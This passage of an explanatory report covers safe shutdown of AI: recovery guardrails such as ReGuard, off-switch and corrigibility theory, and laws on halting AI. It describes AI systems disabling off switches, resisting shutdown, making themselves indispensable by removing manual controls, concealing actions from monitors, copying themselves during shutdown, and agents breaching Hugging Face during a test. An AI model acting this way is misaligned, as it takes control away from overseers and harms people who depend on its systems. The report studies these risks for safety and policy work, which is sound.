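$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

where *z* is what the agent knows about the situation from text and *π* is a way of acting. *V* is the smallest margin that would remain if the agent did everything it could to stay safe. If *V* is negative, failure is inevitable, so the situations in which *V* is zero or positive correspond to the viability kernel. The same training gives ReGuard a monitor, which estimates whether an action leaves a way out, and a recovery policy, which chooses the action with the best estimate.

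Pandya and colleagues tested it in three simulations:

- **Driving.** A language model steers a vehicle between obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on.
- **Shopping.** An agent has to bring a shopping cart under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items.
- **Advice.** A language model advises a driver, whom another language model plays.

In the first driving test, the recovery policies did all the steering. The baselines included an ideal guardrail given exact information about the simulated world, several language models without special training, and a model trained to choose actions that another language model judged safe.

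| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with exact knowledge | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the ideal and did far better than much larger models, although newer models might assess the danger better without training. Its main weakness was overconfidence. It classified as safe 44 per cent of the actions from which it would fail to recover.

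The researchers then let ReGuard protect three other language models and intervene only when it predicted danger. It achieved the highest success rate with all three. A version of LlamaGuard, a guardrail that can only stop the agent, had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever the guardrail detected danger. Pandya and colleagues call this a way to "cheat", since a real car would keep moving. This LlamaGuard version's success rate was no better than the unprotected models'.

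A recovery policy is useful only if the monitor activates it while a crash can still be avoided. Giving LlamaGuard a separately trained recovery policy barely helped. Its monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm when a crash was already inevitable. The 1-second test in the example of the car and the wall has the same problem.

The other two simulations are weaker evidence. In the shopping test, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. In the advice test, ReGuard's warnings raised the simulated driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, or from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent if the driver listened only to urgent advice. But the researchers had told ReGuard the correct action, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find that action itself.

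### Trusting the fallback

If people add a safety mechanism because they cannot verify a language model, using another language model as the mechanism seems to leave them with the same problem. A fixed stop does the same thing every time, so engineers can check the result in each state where it might act. Even this is easy to get wrong, as the control rods at Chernobyl showed. A recovery that needs judgement has no fixed response to check, and nobody can test ReGuard on every possible shopping page of 500 to 900 tokens (words or parts of words). The fallback agents that Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI suggested for complex tasks would have the same problem.

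An unverified fallback can still reduce risk if it fails on different occasions from the main system. Suppose an agent gets into danger on 1 task in 1,000 and its fallback fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, harm follows on 1 task in 100,000. But the fallback acts only in situations the agent has already failed to handle, and a similar language model may handle them just as badly. If it fails in half of them, harm follows on 1 task in 2,000. Testing the fallback on ordinary tasks would not reveal this common-cause failure.

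Getting out of danger is a narrower task than completing the original mission. Hobbs and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms are generally easier to verify than main controllers, because engineers can ignore goals other than safety, such as speed and comfort. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification each time someone updates the main controller.

For machines with known equations of motion, the evidence suggests that a backup controller can take over. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. As in model predictive shielding, a monitor checks each path to safety that the backup proposes. If a new path fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s using neural networks provably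 avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Engineers no longer have to trust the neural network, but they still have to trust the monitor, the equations and the backup set.

The shopping test shows that recovery can be simple for an AI agent too. The agent needs to know what the customer wants in order to choose items, but it can get the total under budget using only their prices. Removing the five most expensive items lowers the total as much as any five removals can. A short program could therefore get under the budget whenever five removals were enough, and a programmer could prove that it was correct, though it might remove something the customer badly wanted.

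Recovery sometimes takes much of the same work or judgement as the original task. A surgical team that has partly cut out a kidney tumour has to finish cutting and stitch the wound, which is most of the operation. A travel agent's fallback has to decide whether the customer would prefer half a trip or none. A reversionary controller has to complete the task, so much of what made the main controller hard to verify applies to it too.

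Checking a proposed recovery in advance also requires a reliable prediction of what it will do. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's path for the next few seconds far more accurately than anyone can predict how a client will respond to an email. Training ReGuard requires similar predictions, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators do not yet exist for many of the tasks people give to agents.

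## Do theories of AI shutdown assume that being switched off is safe?

Theorists of AI shutdown have mostly studied whether a capable agent would let people switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. To study that incentive by itself, theorists give being switched off a fixed value of zero in many of their models. This leaves out any harm that stopping does, which engineers have to work out when a patient or an aircraft depends on a machine.

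### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know whether the action it is considering would help or harm her. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** The robot bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the switch, and she gets the action's value, *U*.
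- **Ask.** The robot announces the action and waits. The human either allows it and gets *U*, or switches the robot off and gets 0.
- **Switch itself off.** The human gets 0.

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. The robot's incentive to ask is the difference between the value of asking and the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

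This is never negative, so the robot never loses by asking. If it believes *U* could be positive or negative, it gains, because it learns which from the human's decision.

The result depends on the human's judgement. If she might decide badly and the robot is fairly sure of *U*, the robot may do better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. They use it to illustrate poor judgement, but it also leaves open where the car would stop and who would look after the child.

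The paper sets the value of switching off to zero "without loss of generality". This is mathematically sound when there is a single off state, because utility has no natural zero and *U* can measure how much better or worse the action is than being off. But it leaves out how bad being off is. It also doesn't work for a task in which stopping is harmless at one stage and deadly at another, because those two outcomes cannot both have a value of zero.

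### When switching off does harm

Let *c* be the value of switching the robot off. Suppose that continuing is worth +5 or −5 with equal probability, and that the human knows which. If the robot asks, the expected result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(-5, c)$$

| Value of switching off | What the human does if continuing is worth −5 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches the robot off | 2.5 |
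| −3 | Switches the robot off | 1 |
| −10 | Lets it continue | 0 |

Without a switch, the expected result is also 0, so the switch is worthless at *c* = −10. It no longer protects anyone, because the human never has a good reason to use it. The theorem still holds, since the robot loses nothing by asking.

The human also has to know what stopping would do. If she believes stopping is harmless when it is really worth −10, she will switch the robot off whenever continuing is worth −5. The expected result is then −2.5, which is worse than having no switch. A robot that knew the true value of stopping would do better to disable the switch.

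Later versions of the game weaken the case for asking in other ways. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot have different information. Shutdown is still worth zero, but the robot may do best by not deferring, even to a rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for communicating, and a robot with no uncertainty then always disables the switch. In the example above, asking gains 2.5 if stopping is harmless, 1 if it is worth −3, and nothing if it is worth −10. The more harmful stopping is, the smaller the penalty needed to make the robot act without asking.

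Two other models from 2025 assume more firmly that stopping is harmless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an "off" action that leads from any state to a null state, where the reward is zero forever. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task. Neither assumption fits the kidney operation. Both are reasonable for studying incentives, because an agent that resists even a harmless stop is a problem in any setting, but they cannot show that a real stop is safe.

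Switching an AI off can be worthwhile even if it isn't safe. Suppose continuing is equally likely to be worth +5 or −1,000, stopping is worth −10, and the switch is used only in the bad case. The expected result is −2.5 with the switch and −497.5 without it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary between them. The paper concentrates on agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Almost any stop is then better than continuing, so it matters much less whether the off state is safe.

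### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the safety of stopping an explicit condition. In their model, an agent acts, a human may ask it to shut down, and the agent then decides whether to comply. The human's utility *U* depends on what happens, and zero stands for a neutral result. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
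- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing. She may also ask when it isn't necessary.
- **Caution.** The expected utility of shutting the agent down, written *U*<sub>off</sub> below, is at least zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof sorts situations by what the human knows when she decides:

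1. In some situations, stopping is better than continuing. A vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the result is the same as stopping.
2. In all other situations, the expected result is at least as good as stopping.
3. Averaged over all situations, the result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping is worth at least zero.

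In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \;\ge\; 0$$

Obedience and vigilance guarantee only that the agent is no worse for the human than a stop. Caution is also needed, because the stop may itself be terrible.

Carey and Everitt warn that an agent could exploit this by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a town's electricity network, removes the manual controls and then overcharges everyone. Letting it continue is worth −4, but switching it off would cause a long blackout worth −10. A vigilant human therefore leaves it running, although the agent would have stopped if she had asked. The town is worse off even though the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant. If the agent had kept the manual controls working, a stop would have been worth 0, so the human would have switched it off and the town would have lost nothing.

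Carey and Everitt also mention an electricity network as a system that may be dangerous to switch off directly. They suggest that shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user", which is close to a graceful shutdown.

Caution is a weaker requirement than a safe state because it concerns only the average value of stopping. Suppose that in nine situations out of ten, the agent has already done some useful work and stopping is worth +1, but in the tenth it is worth −9. The average is zero, so the agent counts as cautious even though one stop in ten does serious harm. An engineer who needs a safe state would have to check each situation separately.

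Caution is also hard to verify, since its definition includes the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had this function could simply program the agent to maximise it. They suggest rewarding the agent for keeping its effects small or reversible, which does not require full knowledge of what people value.

Utility indifference, an older method, gives an agent a compensating reward for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that the method works if several conditions hold, one of which is that stopping has a non-negative expected utility whatever the agent has done. This condition again assumes that stopping is harmless, and an agent that had dismantled the town's manual controls would violate it.

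### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may also learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying is the more important job. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* describes the aim as an agent that does not learn to avoid future interruptions.

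Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. During an interruption, the robot follows an "interruption policy" chosen by its designers. The robot is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property because it calculates each action's value from the best action that could follow. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, which may be a forced one, so it needs a small modification.

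In "safely interruptible", the word "safely" describes what the robot learns, not what happens when it stops. The definition covers any interruption policy, whether it makes the robot step back from a cliff or freeze on the spot. A robot that drops a patient whenever someone interrupts it could still meet the definition. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible effects.

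An agent that learns to act as if no interruption will come may even become more dangerous to stop, since it has no reason to keep a safe way of stopping available. According to Carey and Everitt, utility indifference has a similar weakness because it does not make an agent prepare for a shutdown request. A later version, causal indifference, makes the agent plan for both receiving and not receiving the request, without giving it a reason to influence which happens. Such an agent has a reason to keep shutdown possible, but designers still have to make sure shutdown does no harm.

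### Plans with an abort button

An agent may also have started processes that continue after it stops. In *Abortable plans*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky describes an AI that builds tiny self-copying machines to paint a car pink. A shutdown button stops the AI but may not affect the machines, while an abort button makes all the machines, including the copies, destroy themselves.

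The abort button works only if the AI designed the machines for it from the start. At every moment, the unfinished work and the abort procedure together must have very little effect on the world. Practical undo systems apply a looser version of this requirement when they hold back an email until an agent's bookings have succeeded.

Some useful plans cannot meet this standard. For example, a surgeon who has partly cut out a kidney tumour cannot leave the patient as if the operation had never begun. To judge whether there was "very little effect", we also need something to compare the result with.

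### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who want to limit an agent's side effects need the same kind of comparison. One common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, d(s, b)$$

Here *d*(*s*, *b*) measures how far the actual state *s* is from a baseline state *b*, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) compares three baselines.

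| Baseline | What it describes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The world when the agent started | The agent may reverse changes made by other people |
| Initial inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own useful work |
| Future inaction | The world if the agent does nothing from now on | Doing nothing may be dangerous |

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) illustrates the problem with initial inaction. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

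The future inaction baseline removes this incentive but fails for an agent already driving a car. Naiff and Goel note that a car about to enter a curve would crash if its software did nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already pointed out that suddenly ceasing to act is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the initial inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

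If an agent is penalised for departing from the normal course of events, treating a crash as that normal course can distort its choices. Suppose that staying on the road earns a task reward of 5 and differs from the crash by 10 units, and that the penalty's weight, *λ*, is 1. Driving properly then scores −5, while crashing scores 0. Some measures penalise an agent only for making fewer future states reachable, so they would not penalise it for avoiding the crash. But they would also fail to penalise any loss that the imagined crash causes too, such as damage to the car.

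*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests replacing inaction with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it performs the task poorly. For the car, this could mean slowing down and pulling over, and for the robot, putting down the box. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar approach, in which experts design the safe policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Replacing inaction in this way means finding a backup controller, which a designer cannot do without knowing a safe state for the machine.

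Another difficulty is that undoing earlier actions is sometimes right. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, or the wind may knock over a vase. The future inaction baseline removes the incentive to undo useful work, but it also removes the incentive to close the door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests using the initial inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the useful work. Lindner and colleagues object to implementing this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete, because the agent would keep earning rewards after finishing and so have a new reason to prevent its own shutdown.

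*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline the result expected if nobody deploys the agent. For a car that a person would otherwise drive, this baseline is an ordinary journey. That suits the paper's purpose of defining when deploying an agent is harmful and when the harm is catastrophic. But the baseline does not show what happens if the software stops halfway round a curve when no human driver is ready.

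### Does caution rule out useful work?

One objection to Carey and Everitt's caution condition is that it might forbid emergency care. If stopping a surgical agent during an operation would kill the patient, the agent seems to fail the condition no matter how many lives it would save.

Whether caution fails depends on what zero means. If zero stands for a healthy patient, caution rules out most emergency surgery. If it stands for what would have happened without the agent, caution permits operating on a patient who was certain to die, because an interrupted operation would leave them no worse off. For a patient in stable health, caution would still rule out an optional operation that could not be stopped safely, which seems right.

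This zero has to be set before the agent starts work. If the town recalculated it after the agent had removed the manual controls, life without the agent would mean a blackout, so the indispensable agent would pass. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by starting their baseline when the agent first becomes available.

Caution can also allow optional operations if someone is ready to take over. Suppose that stopping is worth −10 if the patient is left alone and +15 if a standby surgeon finishes the operation. If the surgeon is available with probability *q*, caution requires

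$$15q - 10(1-q) \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad q \ge 0.4$$

A standby therefore answers the objection, but the formula can be satisfied even if the standby is absent more than half the time. A hospital would require the standby to be present far more often, which is another reason not to rely on an average.

A standby surgeon or controller also costs money, and sharing one between several agents brings back the problem of common causes. If one surgeon covers five robots and a software fault stops all five, one patient gets the surgeon and four do not, for a total of 15 − 40 = −25.

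The objection is strongest where nobody else can do the work and starting it makes people temporarily worse off. An agent repairing a remote town's only water plant might have to shut off the supply first. With no standby, caution would forbid the repair if the expected loss if the agent were interrupted outweighed the benefit of the work already done. This holds even if an interruption is very unlikely, because caution depends only on what would happen if someone stopped the agent. A town might reasonably accept that risk, so caution is too strict as a universal rule.

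Making an agent willing to stop can also make it perform worse, a loss Thorstad calls a "safety tax". One method trains agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Given a choice between a short run that yields one coin and a long run that yields ten, an ordinary agent would choose the long run, while an agent trained this way picks a length at random and collects 5.5 coins on average. Thorstad argues that the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, and that it may not be worth accepting until there is better evidence that agents will resist shutdown when it matters most. The training also doesn't protect a patient whose operation is interrupted, so a surgical agent would still need a standby.

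## Do laws require a halt or a safe state?

Most rules on stopping AI require a halt and leave open what happens afterwards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. A law could go further, for example by requiring a hospital to keep a standby surgeon ready whenever a surgical AI operates.

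The table compares two EU laws, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed and a bill now before the US Congress.

| Text | Halt | Safe end state | Repair of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to intervene in the system or stop it | Required, but not defined | People must be able to reverse an output, but have no duty to do so |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines need an emergency stop | The stop must not create additional risks | None |
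| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | Developers must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | None |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies must be able to shut a system down, and the government may order them to | Regulators must consider backups and disruption | None |

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Under the Act's current text on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people in charge of such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

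Read literally, the clause describes a state in which the system has stopped and is safe. Software that screens job applicants has such a state, because the applications can wait, but an aircraft in flight does not. The wording leaves some room for such cases because it lets a person intervene instead of interrupting the system. A surgeon who takes over from a robot might therefore satisfy the clause without halting the operation. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". But the Act does not define a safe state, and its article on robustness mentions backup plans only as one possible way of coping with faults.

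Article 14 also requires that people be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. An employer can reverse software's rejection of a job applicant while the post is open, but once someone else has started work, the reversal no longer gives the applicant the job.

Article 14 does not apply yet. High-risk systems were due to come under it in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on their type. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 could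 therefore keep selling the same design without a stop button.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. When EU regulators write aviation rules for AI safety components, they must take the Act's requirements into account, but they can adapt those requirements to a machine that has to stay in the air.

### Emergency stops on machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. If necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. For example, a press that has trapped a worker's hand may need to open, because stopping in place would keep the hand trapped.

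Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, and manufacturers may not use it in place of other protection. Hand-held machines do not need an emergency stop, and neither do machines on which it would not reduce the risk. Under the law, stopping is therefore not always the right response. The law lets a remote supervisor move a self-driving machine to a safe position as well as stop it.

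These rules come close to requiring a safe state, but like ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, they mainly protect people from physical injury.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The Digital Omnibus made it the main law for AI in machines. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission has to add requirements to it that reflect those of the AI Act, including human oversight. EUROGIP notes that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission could usefully specify what the AI Act's "safe state" means for particular kinds of machine.

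### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant they could stop training the model and stop running every copy and modified version under their control. When shutting a model down, they would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

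The bill made an early but weak attempt to deal with the harm a stop can do. A developer could have considered the risk to a hospital or power company, shut the model down anyway and still complied. The bill did not require anyone to prepare a replacement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in part that it covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. The same objection applies to the bill's shutdown rule, since a model's size does not determine how dangerous it would be to switch the model off.

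### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order the shutdown of an AI system. The act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a system's output, cut off all or particular users, and shut the system down.

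The department could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

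Only the first requires actual harm, so the department could often act before anyone was hurt. But incidents during structured tests do not count. The bill might not have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, although its draft text is dated eight days before it.

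An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, confirm that it had obeyed, and tell users about the order and its likely effects "to the extent practicable". It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. The department would then have five days to reply, and failure to reply would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department ruled on it. The bill gives a right to appeal to the company but not to the hospitals or businesses that depend on its system.

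Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill deals with dependent services only indirectly. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require a graduated response, in which a company might slow a system down, disable one of its functions or move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. But the rules need not require a backup, and an emergency order requires only that users be told. The department's standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary and would not be due until 90 days after the binding rules.

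An earlier version of the same model would also be a doubtful backup. It may share the fault that led to the shutdown, and returning to old software can make the problem worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. According to an article on his office's website, Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. A developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

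### When a halted AI job is safe

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone has to give that order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that under OpenAI's procedure after the Hugging Face breach, an AI monitor alerted staff to suspicious behaviour, and they had to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

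If staff took the full half hour to order a halt, the halt would take only about 2 per cent of the total time. An agent sending a request every five seconds could send 360 before the order and seven more before its output stopped. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which would have left plenty of time. OpenAI also wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

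OpenAI's rule is to stop when in doubt, which makes sense if a needless stop does little harm. That is usually true of a training run. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can resume. If staff halt a run 20 minutes after the last checkpoint, they lose 20 minutes of computing and the time they spend investigating. The saved model can stay inactive on a disk indefinitely, and no customer is waiting for it.

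This changes if the model can act on other computers while it trains or takes a test. According to Perez, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in compromising Hugging Face's infrastructure. Halting their output would have prevented further attacks, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and repair the damage. OpenAI also states in its November account that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. That makes it harder for agents to escape, and a halt is safer because they cannot leave unfinished work on outside computers.

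A deployed service is harder to stop safely, because the company running the model may not know what its customers use it for.

| What the company halts | What the halt leaves | Is that a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run with no outside access | A saved model | Yes |
| Training run whose agents can reach other computers | A saved model, and anything the agents changed | Only if those changes are harmless |
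| Chatbot for general questions | Unanswered questions | Usually, because most users can wait |
| Customers' agents partway through tasks | Bookings, payments and messages | It depends on the stage of each task |
| Model that sets the pumps at a waterworks | Pumps without new instructions | Only if the waterworks can run without the model |

The same 35-second halt could have any of these results. If the company offers one model to many customers, a single order could cause several at once.

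According to Perez, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited.

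The order was aimed at only some users, but the company had no way to cut off just those users, so it stopped the model for everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act might help, because it would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be a much harder test.

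### Who should repair the effects

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses what the laws leave out. Under interruptibility, one of its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, whoever controls the environment an agent acts in is responsible for reverting the agent's effects.

This is a sensible starting point, because the owner of the affected system is often the one who can reverse an action. An airline can cancel a booking in its own system, while the developer of the language model that made the booking cannot. But the airline first has to learn that the agent has stopped and that the traveller no longer wants the flight, and it may prefer to keep the fare. Nobody can reverse some effects, such as a client having read an email. The principle is also not law, so a company faces no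 penalty for ignoring it.

Perez proposes two layers of legal duties. The first would ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where this is possible, including the computing infrastructure it runs on, and authorities would get emergency powers and access to evidence. The second layer, for cases where the stop fails, includes redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

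Such fallbacks would also help when the stop works. Suppose an AI system sets the pump speeds at a waterworks to save electricity. A float switch in each tank could turn its pump on when the water is low and off when it is high. The pumps would use more power, but the town would have water whether the AI had failed, resisted a shutdown or stopped on a government's order. Unlike a float switch, a second AI model might go wrong for the same reason as the first or come under the same order.

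Fallbacks that rely on people fail more easily. For example, a hospital that goes back to paper when its AI system stops needs enough staff who still know the paper procedure.

### A simple stop or a safe state for each sector

A law could require companies to stop a system immediately, whatever the consequences. Inspectors can check whether a model is still producing output much more easily than they can decide whether its customers are in a safe state. Exceptions would also give companies a reason to delay. A company that loses money every hour its service is off could always find a customer who would suffer from a shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent takes over a town's electricity network and removes the manual controls. That agent would get the strongest exemption, because shutting it down would do the most harm.

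A graceful shutdown has another drawback if the agent is resisting control. The agent has to keep acting to finish or reverse its work, and it might use that time to copy itself or hide what it has done, so someone else would have to clean up instead.

The evidence in Perez suggests that missing stops are common. Two language models classified 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. In incidents involving physical harm or AI agents, what was missing was mostly the technical ability to stop. But the study looked at harm that AI had already done, so it cannot show how often a hasty stop would have made things worse.

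Even a simple emergency stop has problems. Anyone may press the emergency button on an escalator, but a sudden stop can make riders fall. People might also fail to press it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and died ten days later. Riders had walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator.

A powerful stop can also be misused. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because the bill leaves the switch with the company and only lets the government order its use. But an attacker who gained control of the switch could interrupt every service that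 relied on the model, with the most damage where those services had no fallback.

The argument for defining safe states sector by sector is that the right end state depends on what the system does. Ventilator standards already go beyond a halt by requiring an alarm, and robotaxi rules do so by requiring a way to move the car. A single definition for all AI would have to be so general that, like the phrase in Article 14, it would give engineers little guidance.

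Sector rules take time, however. The EU postponed Article 14 partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Some systems also belong to no sector, and an agent that books trips, writes software and pays bills could come under several sets of rules or none. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a more general design in which a monitor blocks unauthorised actions, a separate controller keeps the system in a restricted or alternative safe state, and a person has to approve its return to normal. Ahn reports no working version or test results.

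Lawmakers can require both approaches by placing the duties on different organisations. The company that runs the model would have to stop it on a valid order, without first checking on every customer. Hospitals, waterworks and other critical users would have to show their sector's regulators that they could cope without the model.

Fallbacks would also make the stop easier to use. Suppose that a shutdown would avert $1 billion of harm if the alarm is true, but would do $50 million of damage to customers if it is false. By the formula for when stopping is worthwhile, the government should order it only if the chance of real danger exceeds

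$$\frac{50}{50 + 1{,}000} \approx 4.8\%$$

If customers' fallbacks reduced the damage to $1 million, the threshold would drop to about 0.1 per cent. The government could then act on much weaker evidence, which is often all it has early in an emergency.

This division of duties fails where nobody can do the work without AI. If a power company had already replaced its control-room staff and removed its older equipment, a duty to have a fallback would come too late. Regulators would have to impose that duty before the company depended on the AI, when keeping the old equipment still cost relatively little.
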